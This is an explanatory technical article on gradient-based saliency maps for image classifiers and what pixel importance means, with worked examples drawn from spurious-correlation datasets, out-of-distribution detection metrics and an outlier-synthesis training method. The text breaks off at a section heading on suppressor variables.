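# Perturbing objects in images with gradient saliency maps, and how far saliency measures importance

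## Image classifiers, objects and backgrounds

A saliency map scores each pixel of an image by how strongly a classifier's output responds to changes in that pixel. Researchers usually use these maps to explain predictions, but some training methods treat the high-scoring pixels as the part of the image that defines its class. They damage those pixels, leave the background alone, and train the classifier to make low-confidence predictions on the result. Whether this makes sense depends on how well a pixel's score measures its importance.

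### From pixels to probabilities

An image classifier is a function that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one number for each class on a fixed list. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so the input is a list of 150,528 numbers. In a neural network, a feature extractor condenses these into a shorter list, the features, and a final layer combines the features into one raw score per class. These raw scores are called logits and can be any number, positive or negative.

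The softmax function turns logits into probabilities. It raises *e* to the power of each logit and divides by the total:

p_j = exp(z_j) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_C))

Here z_j is the logit of class j and C is the number of classes. If a classifier with two classes gives "waterbird" a logit of 2 and "landbird" a logit of 0, the exponentials are 7.39 and 1, so the probability of "waterbird" is 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%. Logits of 10 and 8 would also give 88%, because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits.

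Softmax also makes the probabilities of the listed classes add up to one. If the only classes are waterbird and landbird, a photograph of a boat still gets a probability for each, and one can be much higher than the other. Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues (2025) point out in *Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* that an input resembling none of the classes can get a high softmax probability merely because it falls on one side of the boundary between them.

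Training adjusts the network's weights until the correct class gets a high probability on labelled examples. With the weights then fixed, one can compute how the output would change if the image changed. The derivative ∂z_c/∂x_j is the rate at which the logit of class c changes with pixel value j. If it is 0.5, raising the pixel value by 0.01 raises the logit by about 0.005, and if it is −0.5, the logit falls by about the same amount. The derivatives for all the pixel values form the input gradient, G, which is usually computed for the logit of the true class.

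The derivative describes only the effect of small changes to a pixel. Because the network is not linear, a large change to the same pixel can have a very different effect. A large derivative shows that this network's logit is sensitive to the pixel, but not that the pixel lies on the bird.

### Object and context

In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier trained to tell cows from camels, using pictures that mostly show cows in green pastures and camels in deserts. It fails on pictures of cows on a beach because separating green landscapes from beige ones was enough to lower its training error. They call a correlation spurious when there is no reason to expect it to keep holding as it did in the training data.

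The proposed remedy, invariant risk minimisation, needs data sorted into environments, which are separate conditions of collection such as different places, times or instruments. Suppose cows stand on grass in 80% of the pictures from one country and in 90% of those from another. The link between cows and grass varies, but the animal's appearance identifies it in both countries. The method therefore searches for a representation of the input on which the same classifier is optimal in every environment. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) addresses the hard question of when a few training environments are enough to find what stays invariant across a wider set.

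A toy model from Arjovsky and colleagues shows why ordinary training goes wrong. A cause X₁ has variance σ², and the target Y equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ². An effect X₂, which corresponds to the grass behind a cow, equals Y plus noise of variance 1. A regression of Y on X₁ alone gives a coefficient of 1, whatever σ² is. A regression on both variables gives X₁ a weight of 1/(σ² + 1) and X₂ a weight of σ²/(σ² + 1). With σ² = 10, those weights are 0.09 and 0.91. The best fit relies mostly on X₂ because it is the less noisy guide to Y in these data, but that fit fails when something changes how X₂ is produced.

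Ming, Yin and Li (2021), in *On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-distribution Detection*, brought the distinction to the problem of unfamiliar images. In their model an image combines invariant features, the cues essential for recognising the class (the shape of a beak, say), with environmental features, which go along with the class but are not essential to it. Regmi, in *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data*, a paper at the 2026 CVPR computer-vision conference, writes this as

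x = ψ(x_inv, e)

where x_inv is the invariant part, e is the environmental part and ψ is whatever combines them into one picture.

The difference between the two versions matters for editing pixels. Ming and colleagues treat the two parts as hidden factors behind the picture, which the combining function may blend in any way. In Regmi's notation, x_inv consists of v numbers, e of t numbers and the image of v + t, so in effect every pixel value belongs to one part or the other. Regmi's version suits a bird pasted onto a lake, but it suits a bird with its reflection in the water less well, and it fails for a class such as "beach", where the label names the context itself.

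In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces that both papers use, no mask separates the invariant part of an image from the environmental part. The task is to tell grey hair from other hair, and the environmental feature is gender. In the training data of Ming and colleagues, 82.9% of the grey-haired people are men. A mask could cut out the hair along its outline, but cues to gender are spread across the face and plausibly include the hair.

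### Waterbirds

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built a dataset in which the object and background are cleanly separated. They used pixel-level outlines to cut birds out of photographs, then pasted them onto scenes of water (oceans and natural lakes) or land (bamboo and broadleaf forests). Seabirds and waterfowl, such as gulls, pelicans and mallards, are labeled "waterbirds", and all other species are labeled "landbirds".

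In the original training set, 95% of the birds of each type appear on the matching background. Just 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Ming and colleagues later trained on versions in which 50%, 70% and 90% of the birds matched their backgrounds, and the supplement to the earlier version of Regmi's paper, *Image-based Outlier Synthesis With Training Data* (2024), gives a figure of about 90%.

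A rule that ignores the bird could label every water scene "waterbird" and every forest scene "landbird". If the bird matches its background in 90% of the training images, this rule is right on 90% of images like them, but wrong on every waterbird in a forest and every landbird on water.

Sagawa and colleagues measured something very close to this in a standard network. After one pass through the training data, its test accuracy was 93.8% on average and 6.7% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. After training to convergence, the figures were 97.3% and 60.0%. So the network learned to use the birds to some extent, but it still got four in ten images wrong in the worst group. The average is still high because it weights each combination by its share of the training set, where mismatched pairs are rare.

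### Inputs from outside the training classes

A deployed classifier will receive images that belong to none of its classes. These images are called out-of-distribution (OOD), while images of the training classes are called in-distribution, or familiar. An OOD detector scores each image and accepts it as familiar if the score reaches a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's largest softmax probability.

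Ming and colleagues define two kinds of OOD input, and Regmi adds a third:

- A conventional OOD input has neither a familiar object nor a familiar background: x′ = ψ(x′_inv, e′). For a Waterbirds classifier, a cat indoors is an example. Ming and colleagues call this kind non-spurious.
- A spurious OOD input has the familiar background without the familiar object: x′ = ψ(x′_inv, e). A boat on a lake would qualify. The Waterbirds tests go further and use scenes of land and water with no bird in them at all.
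- A fine-grained OOD input has an object that closely resembles those of the training classes, such as a hen. The background can be familiar or not, so this kind overlaps with the other two.

To test fine-grained detection, Regmi trains on 90 types of aircraft and tests on ten others, and does the same with 150 and 46 models of car. Regmi largely follows the training procedures of *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark by Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023), but the benchmark uses different terms. *OpenOOD v1.5* sorts OOD datasets into "near" and "far" by how much the images resemble the familiar ones or by how hard they are to detect, regardless of whether the background is shared.

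### Measuring detection

Suppose a detector scores 20 familiar images and 20 OOD images as follows.

| Score | Familiar images | OOD images |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.80 | 9 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 14 |

FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of the familiar ones. A lower FPR@95 is better. A threshold of 0.80 accepts 19 of the 20 familiar images (95%) and four of the 20 OOD images, so FPR@95 is 20%.

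AUROC needs no threshold and is the probability that a random familiar image scores higher than a random OOD image. There are 20 × 20 = 400 pairs. The ten familiar images at 0.95 each score higher than all 20 OOD images, the nine at 0.80 each score higher than 16, and the one at 0.55 scores higher than 14. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 200 + 144 + 14 = 358 pairs, and the AUROC is 358/400 = 89.5%. Random scores would give about 50%, and higher is better.

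Papers disagree about which images count as positives in FPR@95. The first version of the benchmark, *OpenOOD* (2022), treats familiar images as the positives, as above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the positives, so FPR@95 is the share of familiar images that the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of the OOD ones. In the table, the detector must reject everything at 0.90 or below to catch at least 19 of the 20 OOD images. That also rejects ten familiar images, so the same detector's FPR@95 is 50% instead of 20%. AUROC is the same under both conventions. Some of the wording in Regmi's paper fits one convention and some fits the other, so its FPR@95 figures are safer to compare with one another than with those of other papers.

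Ming and colleagues used these measures to quantify the harm that a spurious correlation does. They trained networks on Waterbirds and tested them on empty land and water scenes, with a score computed from the logits. FPR@95 was 59.89% when bird and background agreed half the time, 74.22% at 70% agreement and 74.39% at 90%. The spread across four runs was around 12 points, so the direction is more trustworthy than the exact size of each increase. Even at 50% agreement, where the background carries no information about the label, the networks accepted well over half of the empty scenes.

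The errors are what one would expect if the background drives the prediction. On average, the classifiers labelled 93.9% of the OOD images with water as waterbirds and 80.7% of those with land as landbirds. A better score does not solve the problem. When Ming and colleagues scored images by the distance of their features from those of the training classes, FPR@95 at 70% agreement fell to 0.80% for conventional OOD inputs but was still 69.35% for spurious ones.

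### Training on outliers

Ordinary training uses familiar images only, and nothing in it penalises a confident answer on anything else. Outlier exposure, which Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, introduced, adds that penalty. The classifier trains on labelled images x and on outliers x′ together, with the loss

−log p_y(x) + λ · H(U, p(x′))

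The first term is small when the correct class y gets a high probability. The second is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution U and the prediction for the outlier, which is smallest when every class gets the same probability. The constant λ, set to 0.5 in the image experiments, balances the two terms. For a classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes, training with a large collection of web images as outliers reduced the share of familiar images wrongly flagged from 34.9% to 9.5%, measured at the threshold that catches 95% of outliers. The test outliers came from different datasets than the training outliers.

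Hendrycks and colleagues found that varied real images were enough for this. Familiar images distorted with noise did not help, because the classifier quickly memorised the noise pattern and got no better at detecting anything new. A classifier can lower its loss by using any difference between outliers and training images, even a useless one. If the outliers for Waterbirds are photographs of cars in the street, for example, the classifier can learn to give uncertain predictions for streets and still label every lake "waterbird". An outlier that keeps the lake but lacks a recognisable bird prevents this. The same background then occurs with both the label "waterbird" and a fifty-fifty target, so the classifier has to use the bird to distinguish them. ASCOOD, Regmi's training method, makes such virtual outliers from training images by damaging the pixels that an attribution method (a procedure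 for scoring pixels) ranks highest.

Regmi's experiments give this argument some support. With car photographs as outliers, outlier exposure lowered FPR@95 on the spurious Waterbirds test to 33.26%, from 60.41% for a plain classifier scored by its largest softmax probability, so outliers with a foreign background can help. On CelebA, the same approach raised it from 56.00% to 100%. ASCOOD did better on both, but Regmi attributes only part of the gain to the shared background. ASCOOD also rescales the network's features before the final layer, and comparing whole methods cannot separate the two effects.

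## How saliency maps are computed

The simplest attribution method uses the input gradient at each pixel as that pixel's score. Most other methods multiply the gradient by the pixel values, average it over several images, or change the rule for computing it, in an attempt to improve the scores. The results often look cleaner, but some of these methods lose the sign of the gradient, which matters when adding the scores to an image or subtracting them from it.

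### Raw gradients

Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed gradients as a way to explain single predictions of any classifier. With two classes, their explanation of an input x₀ is the list of derivatives of p, the probability of the positive class:

η(x₀) = ∇p(x) at x = x₀

The signs and sizes of the entries mean the same as they do for a logit. In one of their examples, a classifier separates the iris species *versicolor* from two others, *setosa* and *virginica*. The explanations for the two other species point in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would show only that petals matter.

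Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers and took the derivative of the logit instead of the probability. Near the image x₀, the logit of class c is approximately linear:

z_c(x) ≈ z_c(x₀) + Σ_j G_j · (x_j − x₀_j)

In a linear classifier, G_j would be the fixed weight of pixel value j, and its size would be a natural measure of importance. In a deep network, the linear approximation holds only close to x₀. Simonyan and colleagues describe the pixels with the highest saliency as those that need to change least to affect the class score most. They expected these pixels to lie on the object, though the formula does not guarantee it.

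A saliency map takes little computation because backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, finds the derivatives for all the pixel values in one backward pass. It applies the chain rule from the output back to the input. Most of the nonlinearity in these networks comes from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which turn a number u into max(0, u). In the backward pass, a ReLU passes the derivative on unchanged if u was positive and replaces it with zero otherwise.

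The choice between logit and probability makes a real difference. With two classes, the gradient of the probability is

∇p_c = p_c · (1 − p_c) · (∇z_c − ∇z_other)

If the logits are 2 and 0, the factor p_c(1 − p_c) is 0.105. If they are 10 and 0, it is 0.000045, so the gradient of the probability almost vanishes when the classifier is most confident. The gradient of the logit avoids this problem, but it gives a positive score to a pixel that raises every logit by the same amount, even though such a pixel leaves all the probabilities unchanged. *Not Just A Black Box* (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016) corrects for this by subtracting each final-layer weight's average over the classes from the weight itself.

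Raw gradients look noisy, with high scores scattered over the image, and they can be zero for inputs that clearly matter.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) investigated the noise in saliency maps by gradually changing an image by an amount too small for a person to notice. The network classified every version correctly, but the derivatives for the red, green and blue values of a single pixel fluctuated sharply. This suggests that much of the noise comes from small-scale variations in the function the network computes. The paper did not rule out the possibility that scattered pixels really are central to the network's decision.

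### Saturation

The other weakness shows up in a function with two inputs:

z = min(1, x₁ + x₂)

*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a small network that computes h = max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂) and then z = 1 − h. The inputs x₁ and x₂ could stand for two cues for a waterbird, such as its bill and its webbed feet, either of which is enough to identify it.

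At the point (1, 1) the sum is 2, well above the cap, so z is 1. Raising x₁ to 1.01 or lowering it to 0.99 leaves z at 1, and the same is true of x₂, so both derivatives are zero. Removing either cue entirely, which moves the point to (0, 1) or (1, 0), also leaves z at 1, and z drops to 0 only when both are removed.

This is called saturation. The inputs have already raised the output as far as they can, so small changes to them no longer affect it. The gradient measures the effect of small changes correctly, but it doesn't show how the output reached 1.

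### Gradient times input

A simple modification multiplies each derivative by the pixel value:

score_j = x_j · G_j

In a linear model, the gradient times the input is the input's contribution to the output. A weight of 2 on an input of 3 adds 6. In a network, this product estimates, to first order, how much the logit would fall if the pixel value were zero. At (0.3, 0.2), where the example is not saturated, both derivatives are 1, so the scores are 0.3 and 0.2, and they add up to the output of 0.5.

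At (1, 1) the scores are 1 × 0 = 0 for both inputs, so multiplying the gradient by the input does not fix saturation. Layer-wise relevance propagation is a method that passes the output score back through the layers in proportion to each unit's contribution. In their 2016 paper, Shrikumar and colleagues also show that this method reduces to gradient times input in networks with piecewise linear units, provided the calculation includes the bias terms, so it has the same problem there.

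Multiplying by the image has side effects too. A pixel with the value 0 always gets a score of 0. Smilkov and colleagues point out that if 0 stands for black, the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly recognises the ball. A sharp edge in the photograph can also produce a sharp edge in the map when the gradient has none, so some of the apparent improvement may come from the photograph rather than the gradient.

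The meaning of zero also depends on preprocessing. Many pipelines subtract the average colour from each image, which makes zero a mid-tone and gives dark pixels negative values. If such a pixel has the value −0.4 and the derivative 0.5, its score is −0.2, even though raising its value would raise the logit. The sign of the score describes the pixel's contribution relative to zero and no longer shows whether to raise or lower its value to increase the logit.

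### SmoothGrad

SmoothGrad addresses the noise. It makes n copies of the image, adds fresh random noise to each, computes the gradient for every copy and takes the average:

SG(x) = (1/n) · Σ_i G(x + ε_i), with each ε_i drawn from N(0, σ²)

N(0, σ²) is the normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues judged by eye that a σ of 10% to 20% of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values worked well, and that increasing the number of copies beyond 50 made little visible difference. Using 50 copies requires about 50 gradient computations instead of one.

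It may seem odd that adding noise removes noise. The explanation is that SmoothGrad estimates the exact gradient of a different function. Let f be the logit, and define a blurred version of it as the average over all possible noise:

f_σ(x) = E[f(x + ε)]

If x moves by a small amount, every noisy copy moves by the same amount. The change in f_σ is therefore the average of the changes in f at the copies, which means that

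∇f_σ(x) = E[∇f(x + ε)]

SmoothGrad estimates the right-hand side with n samples. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, derive the equation in general form and show that the estimate is unbiased and converges as n grows. For bounded gradients, *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) shows how many samples are enough to bring the estimate within any chosen distance of the blurred gradient with high probability.

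With σ fixed, taking more samples only reduces the random error in estimating the gradient of f_σ. It does not bring the result closer to the gradient at x, because SmoothGrad describes a neighbourhood of the image rather than the image itself. Recovering the raw gradient requires shrinking σ, and *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) proves that SmoothGrad converges to it as σ goes to zero.

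A function of one variable shows how far apart the two can be:

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x)

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over copies of the input with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ added. The function f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(1000x) shows how this average can differ from the raw gradient. f never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its derivative, 1 + 10 · cos(1000x), swings between −9 and 11. With σ = 0.1, the averaged derivative is 1 to many decimal places. At a point where the derivative is −9, raising x by 0.0001 lowers f by about 0.0009, as the raw gradient predicts, while raising x by 0.1 raises f by about 0.1, as SmoothGrad predicts. Which prediction is more accurate depends on the size of the change, and for a very small step it is the raw gradient's.

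SmoothGrad does little to correct saturation at the usual noise levels. In the example at (1, 1), each derivative is 1 for a noisy copy whose inputs sum to less than 1, and 0 otherwise. Averaged over many copies, each derivative approaches the probability that the noise lowers the sum from 2 to below 1. With σ = 0.2 this probability is about 0.0002, so averaging 50 copies almost always gives exactly zero. With σ = 0.5 it rises to 0.08, but a photograph with that much noise is hard to recognise.

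Noise can also push pixel values outside their valid range. A black pixel at 0 falls below the range in half of the noisy copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) attributes part of the remaining noise in SmoothGrad maps to such samples and puts their proportion as high as 12.62%. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) recommends keeping every noisy image within range, but clipping the images means the noise is no longer normally distributed, so the result is not exactly the gradient of f_σ.

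The original paper supports SmoothGrad mostly with visual evidence. Smilkov and colleagues inspected a random sample of 200 images and judged SmoothGrad's maps more coherent than raw gradients, but they acknowledged that there was no ground truth to measure against. A map can look clearer to people without representing the network more accurately.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, started from saturation. They required that if an input and a reference input differ in just one value, and the outputs differ, that value must get a nonzero score. Raw gradients fail this test whenever the output has flattened out. Integrated gradients passes it by adding up the gradients along a straight line from the reference input, the baseline x′, to the actual input x:

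IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + t(x − x′))/∂x_i dt

F is the output under study, and t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input.

With the baseline (0, 0) in the example, the points on the line are (t, t), and the sum of the inputs is 2t. While t is below 0.5, the sum is below 1 and both derivatives are 1. After that, both are 0. The integral is therefore 0.5 for each input, and multiplying it by x_i − x′_i = 1 gives a score of 0.5. The two scores add up to 1, which equals the change in output from z(0, 0) = 0 to z(1, 1) = 1.

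This property is called completeness:

Σ_i IG_i(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

The attributions sum to the total change in F because the terms (x_i − x′_i) · ∂F/∂x_i add up to the rate at which F changes along the line, and integrating that rate gives the total change. Comparing the sum with the total change also checks the computation. In practice, one approximates the integral with an average over m points on the line. With m = 25 in the example, 12 of the 25 points lie before the flat part, so each input gets 0.48 and the sum is 0.96. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points per image, each requiring one gradient computation, usually bring the sum within 5% of the right value, and they advise using more if the error is larger.

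The scores depend on the baseline as well as the input. In the example, the input stays at (1, 1) and only the baseline changes:

| Baseline | z at baseline | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. With the baseline (1, 0), the output is already at its cap before x₂ rises, so there is no change to attribute. The scores can show where the evidence for a class is only if the baseline lacks that evidence.

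For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture as the reference, on which the networks give a score near zero. They note that an image of pure noise also signals the absence of objects. The reference needs more than a low score, because a tiny, carefully chosen perturbation can make a picture of a different object score zero for the class in question, and traces of that picture would then show up in the map. A known drawback of black is that the factor x_i − x′_i is zero for every black pixel, so the plumage of a black bird gets a score of zero in the map however much the classifier relies on it. Shrikumar and colleagues (2017) suggest choosing a reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against, and in some cases using several.

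Completeness fixes the sum of the scores but not how it is divided among the inputs. If the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x₁ first and x₂ second, then x₁ gets the whole 1 and x₂ gets nothing. The opposite order reverses the scores. The main argument for the straight line is that it treats the two inputs alike. Sundararajan and colleagues presented integrated gradients as the only path method with this symmetry, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives four sets of axioms, each of which singles out integrated gradients within a class of methods. One set combines completeness, linearity, a score of zero for inputs that the function does not use, and a condition on how symmetric inputs compare.

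Symmetry does not always determine how credit is divided among inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with a zero baseline, integrated gradients gives all the credit to x₁, the smaller input. The Shapley value, from game theory, averages over the two orders in which the inputs can be raised from the baseline, and gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective.

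DeepLIFT (Shrikumar et al., 2017) gets a similar result from a single backward pass. It replaces the derivative at each unit with the change in the unit's output from the reference, divided by the change in its input. In the example, the input to the ReLU falls by 2 between (0, 0) and (1, 1), from 1 to −1, while its output h falls by 1. The ratio is 0.5, and each input again gets 0.5. The usual chain rule does not hold for such ratios, so two networks that compute the same function by different steps can get different DeepLIFT scores, which cannot happen with integrated gradients.

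### Guided backpropagation

Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014), in *Striving for Simplicity*, wanted sharper pictures of what activates a unit deep inside a network. They changed the backward pass at the ReLUs. An ordinary ReLU blocks the derivative if its input u was not positive. Guided backpropagation also blocks it if the derivative R arriving from the layer above is negative:

R_below = R, if u > 0 and R > 0; otherwise 0

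Guided backpropagation is meant to remove signals from units that lower the activation under study. Springenberg and colleagues state that the result is not a true gradient, and the two-input example shows how much it can differ from one.

Guided backpropagation's scores depend on how the network is built as well as on the function it computes. At (0.3, 0.2) the true derivatives are both 1. In the network z = 1 − h, the derivative that reaches the ReLU is −1, because h lowers z. Guided backpropagation blocks this negative derivative and gives both inputs a score of 0. For non-negative inputs, the same function can be written as max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), where s = x₁ + x₂. In this second network, the derivative that reaches the first ReLU is positive, so it passes through and both scores are 1. At (1, 1) the true derivatives are 0, but the second network still gives scores of 1, because guided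 backpropagation blocks the negative derivative at the other ReLU that should cancel them.

On photographs, guided backpropagation outlines objects crisply, but the outlines depend little on the class being explained. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) found in *Grad-CAM* that the maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical in a picture containing both animals.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju and colleagues therefore moved the calculation away from the pixels. A convolutional network slides small filters over the image, and each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers for how strongly it responds at each place. The last convolutional layer combines fairly abstract features, such as parts of objects, with a rough record of where they are. Grad-CAM first computes a weight for each feature map A^k by averaging the derivatives of the logit over its Z cells:

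w_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂z_c/∂A^k_ij

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

L_ij = max(0, Σ_k w_k · A^k_ij)

Suppose two feature maps have weights 0.5 and −0.2. A cell where their values are 2 and 1 gets 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8. A cell where their values are 0 and 3 gets −0.6, which is replaced with 0. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative totals this way because those areas probably belong to other classes, and they found that the maps located objects less well without this step.

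In some networks, the final layer takes the average of each feature map as its input. The derivative is then the same in every cell within each map and proportional to that map's final-layer weight, so Grad-CAM avoids the rapid fluctuations of pixel gradients. Before Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, the cell totals also add up to the logit, apart from the bias and a constant factor.

Grad-CAM maps lack detail. In the older networks VGG and AlexNet, the map has 14 by 14 cells, so each cell stands for a block of about 16 by 16 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Such a map can show where a cat is, but not whether its stripes mattered. To recover the detail, Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the map to the size of the image and multiplies it by the guided backpropagation scores, but this brings back the problems of guided backpropagation.

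### From scores to a picture

A gradient has three signed numbers per pixel, one for each colour. Turning these into a greyscale map, which has one brightness value per pixel, requires several decisions, some of which matter as much as the choice of method.

The main choice is whether to keep the sign of each derivative. Simonyan and colleagues take absolute values, then use the largest value across the three colour channels. Smilkov and colleagues also found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They suggest this is because a dark ball on a bright background can have negative derivatives where a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, even though both are balls. They recommend keeping the sign for handwritten digits, where it is informative because the digits are always white on black. Sundararajan and colleagues add up the colour channels, and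 for retinal photographs they show positive scores in green and negative ones in red. Their map has negative scores inside the lesions and positive scores around the edges, a pattern that absolute values would hide.

For viewing, dropping the sign is often harmless. For editing an image it is not. Consider a pixel whose derivatives for red, green and blue are 0.5, −0.6 and 0.1. Multiply the scores by 0.01, add them to the pixel, and the logit changes by approximately the following amounts:

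| Processing of the scores | Scores for red, green, blue | Change in the logit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5, −0.6, 0.1 | +0.0062 |
| Capped at ±0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, 0.1 | +0.0056 |
| Zero if the size is below 0.3 | 0.5, −0.6, 0 | +0.0061 |
| Negative scores set to zero | 0.5, 0, 0.1 | +0.0026 |
| Absolute value | 0.5, 0.6, 0.1 | −0.0010 |
| Largest absolute value for all colours | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0 |
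| Sum over the colours for all colours | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the scores reverses each change. If the scores keep their signs, adding them reliably raises the logit and subtracting them lowers it, as long as the step is small. Adding their absolute values lowers the logit for this pixel but could raise it for another. Summing the scores across the colour channels keeps a sign, but here the colours cancel out, so the pixel would look irrelevant.

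A few pixels often have far larger gradients than the rest, and if they set the brightness scale, everything else turns black. Clipping prevents this by capping extreme scores. Smilkov and colleagues cap them at the 99th percentile, which affects about 500 of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 by 224 image. Clipping a signed map at equal positive and negative limits changes the sizes of scores but not their signs. Rescaling a map to run from 0 to 1 is riskier. If the scores run from −0.6 to 0.5, a score of zero becomes 0.55, and anyone who uses the rescaled values as scores will treat every pixel as positive.

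Thresholding turns the map into a selection of pixels. Simonyan and colleagues separate object from background by taking the top 5% of pixels as examples of the object and the bottom 30% as examples of the background. They then use colour to extend the selection, because a saliency map may cover only the most distinctive part of an object. To draw a box around an object, Selvaraju and colleagues keep the pixels above 15% of the map's maximum. Taking a fixed percentage of pixels selects the same number whatever the object's size, while a threshold based on the maximum lets the number vary but makes it depend on a single extreme value.

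Thresholding can preserve the sign of the gradient. ASCOOD ranks gradient values by size, keeps a chosen share of the largest with their signs, and sets the rest to zero.

### Convolutional networks and vision transformers

Raw gradients, gradient times input, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients require only that the output be differentiable with respect to the pixels, so they work for both convolutional networks and vision transformers. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and lets every patch exchange information with the others. Guided backpropagation is harder to apply to vision transformers because its rule is for ReLUs, and they usually have smoother activation functions. Grad-CAM needs feature maps with a spatial layout. A transformer's patch features can be arranged into a grid, but the patches have already exchanged information, so a grid cell may reflect other parts of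 the image.

Transformers also have attention weights, which set how much each patch draws on the others. Sundararajan and colleagues warned against using such weights directly as a saliency map for an earlier kind of language network, in which information could also reach the output by routes other than attention. Vision transformers have such routes too, since each layer carries its input forward and transforms it separately from the attention step.

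Regmi's ASCOOD, published in 2026, still uses the oldest of these methods, the raw input gradient, to alter its training images. ASCOOD has to compute scores for images throughout training, and the raw gradient takes only one backward pass. SmoothGrad, with 50 gradients per image, or integrated gradients, with 20 to 300, would require far more computation.

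## What it can mean for a pixel to be important

"This pixel is important" can mean at least four things. Three are about the classifier: a small change in the pixel would change the output, the pixel contributes a share of the output, or removing the pixel would change the output. The fourth is that the pixel carries information about the true label, whether or not the classifier uses that information. A pixel can be important in any one of these ways without the others.

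### Four definitions

Let f(x) be the output under study, usually the logit of the true class, and let x′ be a baseline image, such as a black one.

Sensitivity is the pixel's entry in the input gradient:

G_j = ∂f/∂x_j

It needs no baseline.

Contribution is a pixel's share of the difference between the output for the image and the output for the baseline. The scores φ_j of the d pixel values must add up to that difference:

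φ_1 + … + φ_d = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated gradients produces such scores, and so does SHAP, a family of methods based on the Shapley value.

The removal effect is the drop in the output when the baseline value replaces the pixel:

R_j = f(x) − f(x with x′_j in place of x_j)

Association does not involve the classifier at all. If X_j is the pixel value and Y the label, both varying from image to image, the pixel is associated with the label when

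P(Y | X_j) ≠ P(Y)

Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, treat association with the label as a necessary condition for an input to be important. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI needs formalization*, turn this condition into a test for attribution methods. A method passes if it gives significant scores only to inputs associated with the label.

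Three small functions show that sensitivity, contribution and removal effect are independent of one another. The baseline is zero for all three, and integrated gradients divides the total change in output from that baseline among the inputs.

| Function and input | Score for | Sensitivity | Contribution | Removal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| min(x, 1 − x) at x = 1 | x | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| min(1, x₁ + x₂) at (1, 1) | x₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
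| min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₂ | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The function min(x, 1 − x) is highest for a mid-grey pixel and zero for both black and white. Slightly darkening a white pixel raises the output, but replacing it with black leaves the output at zero. The function min(1, x₁ + x₂) is the saturated example, in which either input is enough. With min(x₁, x₂), both inputs are necessary. If x₂ is larger than x₁, a small change in x₂ has no effect, but setting x₂ to zero reduces the output to zero.

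Pixels can be associated with a class even when they have no sensitivity, contribution or removal effect. For example, webbed feet are good evidence of a waterbird even if the classifier ignores them.

Association is an awkward criterion for photographs. A bird can appear anywhere in the frame, so the pixel at a fixed position may have almost no association with the label, even if the bird covers it in this image. It makes more sense to ask whether the content of a region is associated with the label. Association also doesn't distinguish invariant features from environmental ones, such as the water behind a waterbird, unless we also require it to hold across settings.

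### Suppressor variables

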